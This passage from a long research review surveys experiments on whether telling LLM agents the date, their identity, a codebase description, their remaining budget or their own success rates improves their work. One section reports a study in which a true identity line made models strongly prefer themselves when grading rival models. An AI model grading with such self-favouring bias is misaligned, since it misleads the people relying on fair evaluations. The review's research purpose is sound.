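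General warnings that facts can change don't seem to help either. In a separate paper with the same short title, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) prompted models to consider whether a fact was the kind that changes. The models' responses mentioned change more often but were no more accurate.

Search agents that are given the right date can still lose track of it while they work. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 320 questions in Chinese whose answers change often, such as a city's average temperature over the past three days. A program fetched the correct answer from the web while each agent worked. All the agents had the exact time in their system prompts and were told to convert words like "yesterday" into dates, but the best still averaged only 46.5% over six days in January 2026.

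One question was about exhibitions starting "this month" at the museum of a city where an institute had opened on October 28, 2025. An agent identified the city but then searched for exhibitions in October 2025, even though its prompt gave the date as January 14, 2026. Zhou and colleagues attribute 20% of failures to errors about time and 45% to poor searching and reading.

Better instructions helped one model, Qwen3-235B. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.6% when the prompt stressed real-time awareness, to 28.2% when it also required the model to work out relative dates, and to 30.6% when it distinguished dates found in search results from the present. None of these changes isolates the effect of the timestamp.

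Zhou and colleagues also credit a stronger warning about the current date with raising accuracy on medium-difficulty questions to 40.4% on January 20, but the warning may well have had no effect. Accuracy on those questions was already 40.2% on January 15 without the warning, and there was no run without it on January 20 for comparison. On the hardest questions, accuracy fell from 44.1% on January 15 to 37.3% on January 20 with the warning.

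### A model's own name

There appears to be no controlled test of whether telling a model its true identity, as in "You are Claude, made by Anthropic", improves its work on ordinary tasks. This is surprising, because almost every provider includes such a line and identity would be one of the most important facts to withhold under a safety proposal. The closest experiments measure outcomes other than accuracy.

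*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) added one line stating the model's true identity to the system prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across eight variants of the test, the line brought back the large preference for themselves that the models had shown in an earlier experiment, along with a strong association between their own names and the word "me". A true identity line can therefore change what a model does, but not necessarily for the better. A company that uses a model to grade rival models' answers might get fairer grades by leaving the line out.

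*Forty Questions* (2026) provides a rough comparison because it tested models given a made-up role. It identified models by matching their one-word answers against profiles of 94 models. Fourteen models answered 31 questions four times each. The method picked the right model 100% of the time with no system prompt, 94% with "You are a helpful assistant" and 91% with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant". The false name therefore lowered identification accuracy by only three percentage points more than the generic prompt did. The experiment measured how recognisable the answers were, and a less recognisable answer can be just as correct.

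A proper test would compare prompts that add the model's true name, a false name, a neutral line or nothing, using two sets of tasks. One set would be ordinary work such as mathematics and translation. The other would concern the model itself, such as stating how much text it can read at once or writing a program that calls it.

### Files that describe a codebase

The best evidence on telling a model about its surroundings comes from coding agents. Many programmers give these agents a project file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that explains how the code is organised, which commands run the tests and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features.

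They ran four agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. The first set of 300 tasks came from popular projects that had no such file. The second set of 138 came from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task both without a file and with one that its own software had generated from the code. On the second set, the agents also attempted each task with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's changes passed all the tests.

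| File supplied | Change in tasks solved (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated, less familiar projects | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, less familiar projects | +2.4 | 0.21 | about +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that cost rose is much stronger. With the developers' file, the average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 for Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2. The agents read and followed the files, which led them to explore and test more, and this extra work added to the cost whether or not it solved the task.

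*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a null result like this: the average effect may be small, gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. With 138 tasks from 12 projects, a real gain of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected. The experiment also did not test an irrelevant file of equal length, so harm from the extra text could have offset a benefit from the file's content.

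At least for generated files, I think the most likely reason for the weak effect is that the agents could find the same information themselves.

The software wrote each generated file from code that the agent could open anyway. Developers can add what the code does not show, such as an unwritten convention. Their files did about 4 points better than generated ones (p = 0.038), which is the expected direction, but the difference would not be significant after correcting for the paper's four comparisons. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions the agent needs and cannot find in the project's existing documentation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise suggests that a short, specific command could be worth including if it spares the agent a failed search.

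These results fit Carlsmith's doubt that coding needs much situational awareness, but they support it only weakly, because every agent without a file could still list the project's contents, run its tests and read the error messages. The experiment measured how much a written description helps an agent that can inspect the project for itself. An agent that couldn't do so would presumably perform far worse.

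### Whether the answer depends on the fact

The average effect of supplying a fact depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose the correct answer depends on the fact in a share d of tasks. If the fact raises the score by G points on those tasks and lowers it by H points on the rest, the average gain is

d · G − (1 − d) · H,

which is positive only when d is greater than H/(G + H). For a model's name, d is probably close to zero on ordinary work. For the Vietnamese wards that changed province it is 1, which is why the date could be worth 46 points there and nothing detectable on school mathematics.

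G can be small even when the answer depends on the fact. An agent that can read the code gains little from a description of it. Telling a model the date doesn't help if it never learned of the Vietnamese reform, because it still lacks the information it needs. When Phan and Nguyen gave seven such models a passage describing the new units, they answered 71–98% of questions correctly. Other models know about the reform and the date but still answer with the old units, as most did when the date was in the system prompt.

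H is not always zero either. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned some wards that had stayed in the same province to a neighbouring one, which lowered their scores on unchanged wards by 18 to 21 points. The date raised each model's score on changed wards by at least 30 points. With a gain of 30 points and a loss of 21, the date would help on average only if more than about 41% of the addresses had changed province. A larger gain would lower that threshold. Phan and Nguyen advise services that handle addresses to include the date in the question and check that answers for unchanged places stay the same.

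## Telling an agent how much it has left to spend

Descriptions of a codebase helped coding agents little, probably because the agents could open the code themselves. A remaining budget is harder to look up. Whoever runs the agent sets a limit on its tokens, money, time or tool calls, and the software stops the agent at that limit whether or not it has an answer. An agent that is given the limit could count its own calls, but it may not, and without the limit it can only guess how much is left.

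### How the Budget Tracker works

The Budget Tracker, which appeared in November 2025, is a small addition to a web search agent. The agent uses ReAct, a common pattern in which it writes out its reasoning before each tool call. It has one tool for searching the web and another for opening pages, with a separate limit on each. Every query or page counts as one unit toward its limit, even when the agent sends several together.

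The opening prompt explains these limits. After each tool result, the software inserts a line with the number of searches used, searches left, pages used and pages left. The agent reads this line before it reasons again, and the prompt requires it to justify its next tool call by what remains. The prompt also includes a spending plan:

| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
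| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | up to 2–3 | explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 | fill the main gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 focused query | at most 1 | check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | answer |

An agent that has used 75 of its 100 searches, for example, sees that 25 remain and should send one focused query instead of a batch of four. If it can no longer use its tools and is still unsure, the prompt tells it to answer "None".

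### Gains in web search

The tracker's developers tested it on BrowseComp (1,266 questions that take persistent browsing to answer), BrowseComp-ZH (289 similar questions in Chinese) and HLE-Search (200 very hard exam questions that require searching). They also built a larger system around it called BATS, short for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling. These are the percentages of correct answers with a limit of 100 uses per tool:

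| Model | Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct | 12.6 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct with tracker | 14.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BATS | 24.6 | 46.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 9.7 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BATS | 14.3 | 34.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 12.2 | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | BATS | 19.1 | 41.5 | 29.0 |

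BATS roughly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BrowseComp, but only 2.0 points of the 12-point rise came from the tracker that tells the agent its remaining budget. Another 4.1 points came from having the agent keep a checklist of what it has tried and adding a step that checks each proposed answer and decides whether to accept it, keep working or start again. The other 5.9 points came from fresh attempts, which the agent makes after accepting an answer until its budget runs out. Another model then picks the best result. BATS also ran about 87 searches per question, compared with 14 for the plain agent.

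The tracker's own gains amount to about 25 more correct answers on BrowseComp, four on BrowseComp-ZH and two on HLE-Search. Scores also vary by chance. When the developers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 14% and 16% on 200 BrowseComp questions, with no trend. That range is as wide as the tracker's largest gain and wider than its gain on HLE-Search, which also has 200 questions. On all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, this kind of noise should shrink to about 0.8 points, so the 2-point gain there is more credible. It would be significant by McNemar's test if fewer than about 150 answers in total had switched between right and wrong, which is plausible, but the overall percentages don't show how many did.

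### What agents do without the tracker

According to the developers, the tracker helps because agents otherwise do about the same amount of searching whatever their budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100, and it opened about 1.3 pages in both cases. It usually stopped once it had a plausible answer, so it left most of the larger budget unused.

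With the tracker and a limit of 10 uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% without the tracker and with a limit of 100. The setup with the tracker ran 40.4% fewer searches and cost 31.3% less. But a limit of 10 would force an agent that averages 14 searches to cut back even without the tracker, so the tracker can't account for the whole reduction. It may have helped the agent maintain its accuracy under the tighter limit.

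The developers also point out that the agent devoted a larger share of its calls to reading pages. It opened 12.9 pages for every 100 searches with the tracker and 9.6 without it. But it opened fewer pages per question with the tracker, 1.09 instead of 1.36. The ratio rose only because the number of searches fell by a larger proportion, so it is weak evidence that the agent read more deeply.

The largest gains came on coding tasks, where agents have the opposite problem. The developers gave Gemini 3 Flash all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the agent resolved 36.8% of them without the tracker and 55.4% with it, at almost the same cost. With a limit of 70, the figures were 63.0% and 70.0%. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance in the selection of tasks. Without the tracker, the agent averaged 46 calls under the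 limit of 50, so many runs must have ended at or near the cutoff.

A coding agent scores nothing if it uses up its budget before submitting its work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports adding a count of commands used to every result because agents without it tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The agents got no plan for using the budget, which suggests that the count can help by itself, although the paper gives no scores comparing agents with and without it.

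The software around a coding agent can prevent much of this loss by automatically submitting the agent's unfinished work, without telling it the budget. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) applied a cap on turns to five sets of recorded coding runs. Simply ending each run at the cap saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8–16 points. Submitting whatever the agent had written by then saved just as much and lowered the success rate by at most 4.3 points.

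The tracker also helped in simulated customer service, but its effect there is harder to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 114 retail tasks four times each. With a limit of 10 tool calls, its average success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%, which is consistent with the agent planning better when calls were scarce. With a limit of 50, it rose from 59.0% to 63.2%, even though the agent used only about seven calls per task with or without the tracker. This second gain seems at least as likely to come from chance or the advice in the prompt as from the agent being more thorough because it knew dozens of calls remained.

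### The number or the advice

The Budget Tracker tells the agent how many calls remain and how to behave at each budget level. The count is a fact about the agent's situation, but anyone could write the advice without knowing the count. An agent might do better simply because the prompt recommends varied queries at first and focused ones later. The published tests of BATS remove its checklist and its checking step but keep the count and the spending plan together. The coding test used the same prompt with minor wording changes. These results therefore measure the combined effect of the count and the advice, and the effect of the count alone could be much smaller.

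A cleaner experiment would give some agents only the count and others only the advice. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models compete by improving programs, the software reports the step number, the money spent and both limits after each action, without advice. Some models still often used all 30 turns, so a count alone doesn't ensure that an agent finishes in time.

The best attempt to separate the two comes from negotiation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over a job offer with a time limit of four to six minutes. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this rule. All agents learned the total time at the start, and some also saw the seconds left at every turn. For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the countdown raised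 the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% (12 of 300) to 32% (97 of 300). Agents made about equally generous offers with and without the countdown, but accepted far more offers when they could see it.

The model was clearly able to reach a deal, because it did so in 98–100% of negotiations when the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds. Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a reminder, repeated at every turn, that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The reminder contained no number, yet it produced more deals than the countdown did. At least some of the countdown's benefit may therefore come from pressing the agent to settle. Constant urgency suits a task in which agents fail by holding out too long, but it could easily hurt a research agent that still has most of its budget left. An accurate count of what remains could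 help in both situations.

In later tests, the researchers either repeated the original time limit at every turn or told the agents to estimate the time left themselves. Each test also had a new group that saw neither message and another that saw the countdown. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of deals compared with the group that saw neither. The last column has two figures because each test had its own countdown group.

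| Model | Total time repeated | Told to estimate time left | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +12.4 | +28.0, +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +34.0 | +20.7, +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | −2.0 | +9.0, +19.0 |

Repeating the total is close to an ideal control because it adds a line of the same form with no new information. The countdown beat it by 12 to 21 points, so the countdown's content mattered. But GPT-5.1-chat-latest did even better when it had to work out the time left itself. It already had the facts it needed but lacked a prompt to use them. The other two models did much better when given the actual time left than when they estimated it.

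The countdown made a statistically significant difference for only five of the ten model configurations tested. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off closed 31.3% of deals without the countdown and 31.7% with it. Some of the others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed so few deals in any condition that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

Small models also seem to gain little from a tracker in web search. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran BATS with a limit of five searches on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, BATS answered 20–26% of questions correctly, while Search-o1, an agent without a tracker, answered 27–35%. All the agents knew the limit, but they differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the tracker's effect.

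Sun and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. They trained a model with a running count and instructions for using it, then removed both and continued training with only the total stated at the start. This model did best, and giving it the count and instructions again did not improve it further. A model trained with them throughout did worse without them at test time, especially on small budgets. Adding them to an untrained model did not help. As with the website labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the loss from removing information depends on whether the model learned to rely on it. An agent can apparently learn to manage without a running count, at least when it knows the total and has only five searches to track.

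### Estimating what a task will need

To plan its spending, an agent needs to know how much it has left and have some idea of how much the task will take. If it has 1,000 tokens left, for example, it needs to judge whether the task will take 500 or 5,000. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents can do this.

The researchers first let an agent work through a task without enforcing a budget and recorded every step and the resources it used. Then they replayed the run to the same model, one step further each time. At each point, the model saw the history so far, what it had used and a limit. It had to give a range for how much more it would need, or declare that it could no longer finish within the limit. Because the run was already complete, they could compare each answer with what happened. Replaying also kept the resources used for making estimates separate from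 those used for the task. But the estimates could not influence the run, so the experiment measures how well an agent can predict its needs, not whether predicting them would help it do the work.

Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B were tested on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), searching for answers to questions, fixing software issues and running a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. In successful runs, the percentage of ranges that contained the true figure varied from 0% for Qwen on search questions to 50% for Gemini in the warehouse.

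Lin and colleagues found that models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it, in all 20 combinations of model and task. On runs that eventually failed, models still said more than 70% of the time that they could finish, even after using 60% of the budget, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Budget Tracker's developers also noticed that models often underestimate how much they use.

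Simple arithmetic can sometimes replace the model's judgement. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a formula that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage better than the formula, but the formula was often about as good at predicting total cost.

Even these flawed estimates might save money. Stopping each run at the model's first "impossible" answer would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs for Opus 4.7 and 64% for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These effects can be calculated from recorded runs because stopping a run early doesn't change the steps before it. However, the savings include every token after that answer and don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate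 at each step.

The savings also depend heavily on the warehouse. GPT-5.2 would have saved 91% there, but 31% on the puzzles, 20% on software issues and nothing on search questions. The warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms, in which a model declared a run impossible although it succeeded. The warehouse task has no natural definition of success, so the researchers set targets after each run to make half of the runs fail, and some targets were far out of reach. On software issues, the models raised no false alarms in 2,560 predictions and would have saved between 7% and 51% of the tokens in failed runs. This result is more useful to someone running coding agents, although it comes from only 64 runs per model. The tables count false alarms per prediction, but a single one is enough to end a run, so the overall loss in success is hard to check.

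Lin and colleagues argue that estimating a budget is a separate ability from doing the task, citing a correlation of about 0.35. However, they give this figure for three different pairs of measures. In the introduction, it is the correlation between task success and how often the ranges contain the true cost. Later, it is the correlation between task success and predicting whether the agent will finish, and then between that prediction and the accuracy of the ranges. They say the correlation between success and predicting whether the agent will finish covers all 20 combinations of model and task, but their table gives success rates for only 15, because the warehouse task has none. For those 15, the correlation of success works out at 0.44 with the accuracy of the ranges and 0.45 with predicting whether the agent will finish.

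A correlation from so few combinations is very uncertain, but individual cases show more clearly that an agent can be good at a task and bad at estimating its cost. Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (76%), but only 23% of its ranges contained the true cost. Sonnet 4.6 answered 71% correctly, and 37% of its ranges contained the true cost. On software issues, GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate ranges, although three of the other four models fixed more issues. An agent's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it can budget for it. The ability to budget for a task is also different from confidence in solving it.

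## Knowing what it can and cannot do

If a model must answer every question and loses nothing by guessing, its score doesn't depend on how well it judges its own ability. Most exam-style benchmarks work this way. Knowing its ability helps a model only when it can do something other than attempt a task it would fail, such as decline the task, stop early, ask for help, or pass the work to a person or a stronger model. This knowledge should also help an agent divide up a budget.

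Suppose success earns G, failure loses L and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of succeeding should attempt the task if p · G is greater than (1 − p) · L, so p must exceed L/(G + L), which is 50% when G and L are equal. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar cutoff for an agent that can hand a decision to a person. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as using the person's time, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The paper also proves that an agent's expected loss rises if it consistently overestimates or underestimates its chances. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) similarly shows that, for an agent that can hand over to a stronger model partway through its reasoning, better calibration lowers the upper limit on excess loss.

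### Calibration and discriminatory power

A model is well calibrated if it solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Discriminatory power is the probability that a task the model solves received a higher estimate than a task it fails, counting ties as half. Papers usually call this measure AUROC. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Imagine three models that each try four tasks, solving two and failing two:

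| Model | Estimates for tasks it solves | Estimates for tasks it fails | Overconfidence (points) | Discriminatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 95%, 90% | 85%, 80% | 37.5 | 1 |
| C | 95%, 85% | 90%, 80% | 37.5 | 0.75 |

Overconfidence here is the average estimate minus the success rate. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing between tasks. Model B's estimates perfectly separate the tasks it can solve from those it can't, yet with a 50% cutoff it would attempt all four. If we subtracted 37.5 points from each estimate, it would attempt only the two it can solve. With the same correction, Model C would attempt one task it can solve and one it can't, because it ranks a failed task above a solved one. Anyone with a record of a model's results can correct its overconfidence this way, but the correction doesn't improve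 how the model ranks the tasks.

### Predicting success before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested both qualities in three experiments. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, after a warning that accepting a task and failing it would be very costly. The model attempted the task separately. For models that can reason before answering, the researchers set the reasoning allowance to zero, because otherwise a model could solve the task first and base its estimate on the result.

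Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish these tasks appeared to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend in either measure. Most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing the tasks than several GPT and Llama models.

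### What a contract is worth

In the second experiment, each model acted as a contractor and received nine job offers in a row. For each job, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted job paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it did not. The earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in the prompt, along with the model's total profit.

Barkan and colleagues chose 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They built all 512 possible sequences of nine jobs, each solvable or unsolvable, so exactly half of the jobs at each position were solvable. For two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they replaced any "solvable" tasks that the model failed and any "unsolvable" tasks that it solved.

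This design makes it possible to put a price on self-knowledge. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable jobs and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

½ · a − ½ · b.

Accepting every job earns $0 because the gains and losses cancel. Declining every job also earns $0, and so does accepting at random, since a and b are then equal. A model with perfect self-knowledge accepts all the solvable jobs and no others, earning $0.50. A model that accepts 80% of the solvable jobs and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.20, all of which it would lose if it could no longer tell the jobs apart.

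The formula also gives a rough idea of what discriminatory power is worth. Suppose a model's confidence follows a bell curve on the solvable jobs and another of equal width, centred lower, on the unsolvable ones. With the best possible cutoff, it would earn:

| Discriminatory power | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.00 |
| 0.6 | $0.07 |
| 0.7 | $0.14 |
| 0.8 | $0.22 |
| 0.9 | $0.32 |
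| 1.0 | $0.50 |

On these assumptions, the model with acceptance rates of 80% and 40% has a discriminatory power of about 0.78, and a better cutoff would add less than a cent to its profit.

The value of self-knowledge depends heavily on the mix of jobs and the penalty for failure. Suppose a share q of jobs is solvable, success pays $1 and failure costs L dollars. A model that can't tell the jobs apart should either accept them all, for an average of q − (1 − q) · L, or decline them all and earn nothing. A model with perfect self-knowledge accepts only the solvable jobs and averages q, so its advantage is the smaller of q and (1 − q) · L. When 90% of jobs are solvable and failure costs $1, the advantage is 10 cents a job. If failure costs $10, it rises to 90 cents, because a model without self-knowledge should decline everything. If failure costs nothing, as in an ordinary exam, self-knowledge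 is worth nothing. With equal stakes, self-knowledge is worth most when half the jobs are solvable, so 50 cents a job is a high estimate.

It also isn't clear how much of that price is for knowledge of the model itself. Every model had solved all the solvable tasks and failed all the others, so a model could earn the full $0.50 by knowing which Python tasks are hard for language models in general. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that models largely agree on what is hard. Hiding a model's identity might therefore lower its earnings very little in this experiment, even if hiding everything about AI systems' abilities would lower them a great deal.

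### Learning to decline

As results from earlier contracts accumulated, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more, mainly because they declined more often. Their discriminatory power rose only slightly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, while its discriminatory power did not improve. GPT-4.1's discriminatory power rose slightly, but the number of contracts it accepted hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Larger models tended to learn more from experience, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model.

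Declining more often can raise profit only if a model can already tell solvable jobs from unsolvable ones to some degree. For example, a model that accepts 99% of solvable jobs and 90% of unsolvable ones would earn 4.5 cents. If it raised its cutoff until it accepted 70% and 30%, it would earn 20 cents without ranking the jobs any differently. (Both pairs of rates fit the same two bell curves, with a discriminatory power of about 0.77.) Sonnet 3.5 apparently had some useful knowledge from the start but was too confident to benefit from it.

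Whether this counts as gaining self-knowledge depends on what the model learned. A model that lowers its estimates after several failures has learned something true about itself, that it fails about half of these jobs. But this is a single number, and an operator could state it in the prompt or impose a stricter cutoff instead.

Some of the change also seems to reflect caution more than self-knowledge. After nine contracts, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, and many of the larger ones reduced how often they accepted contracts much more than they lowered their estimates of success. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had when it made them, and the best-fitting confidence cutoff for each group correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. A model with a 70% cutoff, for example,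 behaves as though losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as winning one. If many of its estimates are just above 70%, a small drop in confidence will make it decline many contracts.

The prompt may also have contributed to the rise in profit. In it, the models read that an accepted job that failed was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be "more judicious in the future". As with the Budget Tracker, the experiment supplied facts and advice together. Researchers could separate them by giving some models only the advice, some only their true success rate, and some another model's record. Without these comparisons, we can't tell how much of the rise between the first and ninth contracts came from models seeing their own records.

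### When the stakes change

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide roughly rationally given their stated chances of success, and that profits suffer because the models overestimate those chances. This fits their data, but the models wrote the estimate and the decision in the same line, which could make the two more consistent. The stakes also never changed, so the experiment could not test whether a model would adjust its cutoff to different stakes.

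*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't make a question harder. But the models kept answering even when the penalty meant that answering wasn't worth the risk, and their average scores on difficult benchmarks became sharply negative. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty rose, but not in the way that would have maximised their reward. The models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected result.

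DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined how models use information they are given about accuracy. They asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on each prediction or hand the decision to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases. The researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would hand over half its decisions. This ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would hand over most decisions even when the stated accuracy was perfect. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted this threshold.

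They then told two models that an error cost four times as much as handing over, and measured how often each made the better choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy, with more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy and costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from being given the costs unless it could also reason about them. An experiment that gave a model its own accuracy without letting it reason about the implications could therefore make that information look useless.

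Their final test comes close to measuring how much performance drops when a fact about ability is withheld. After training on worked examples that compared the expected costs, Qwen chose correctly essentially every time. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy figures. The 16-point drop probably overstates how much the fact would help an ordinary model, since this one had learned to depend on a number that was always in its prompt. The number was also the simple rule's accuracy, not the model's.

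### Estimates made during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After each call, the agent saw how many it had used and estimated its chance of resolving the issue. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on each issue, although the researchers had expected the agents' estimates to improve as they learned more. The models' confidence rose quickly on the issues they would resolve, which at first improved their discriminatory power, or how well their estimates separated success from failure. But their confidence also rose slowly on the issues they would fail, and discriminatory power eventually fell below its starting level. For all the OpenAI models except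 GPT-5.1 with reasoning, discriminatory power rose as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One agent did the work, and another running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It made one estimate before the work started and another after seeing the finished change. In a further version, it was told to look for bugs in the change before estimating.

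| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discriminatory power before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discriminatory power after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
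| Discriminatory power after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In the contract experiment, an agent gains a dollar for each accepted task it completes and loses a dollar for each one it fails. An agent that accepted all 100 tasks would lose an average of 30 cents per task with GPT, 46 with Claude and 56 with Gemini, while one that declined them all would lose nothing. When success is this rare, a badly overconfident agent can do worse than one that declines every task without assessing it.

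For all three models, estimates separated successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change makes the agent estimating afterwards more confident and distracts it from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the differences are not statistically significant, and the discriminatory power of GPT's estimates before the work could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

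Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model, but it lowered GPT's estimates about equally for successful changes (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). A standard statistical rescaling of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for failed changes than for successful ones, which could mean their judgement improved, but the difference could also be due to chance.

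Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates in Barkan and colleagues' experiment rose as they worked. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to consider whether the approach was sound and look for signs of confusion. The falling estimates were no more useful than the rising ones, because they fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded. The newest models in the two experiments, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and others, such as GPT-4o, are much older. Current models may therefore be better calibrated, particularly if the improvement among Claude models has continued.

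Even a useful estimate made partway through a run may not reflect self-knowledge. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested an untrained agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text simulation. Across different runs at the same task, the agent's confidence separated successes from failures with a discriminative power of about 0.65. The number of steps taken so far alone did better, at 0.68 and 0.75 in two sets of results. Before the first step, the agent's confidence was no better than chance. Barkan and colleagues compared estimates made at the same step, which removes much of the influence of step count. But once an agent had submitted its work, they carried its last estimate forward, so finishing early could still have affected their later figures.

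### Recognising a limit and acting on it

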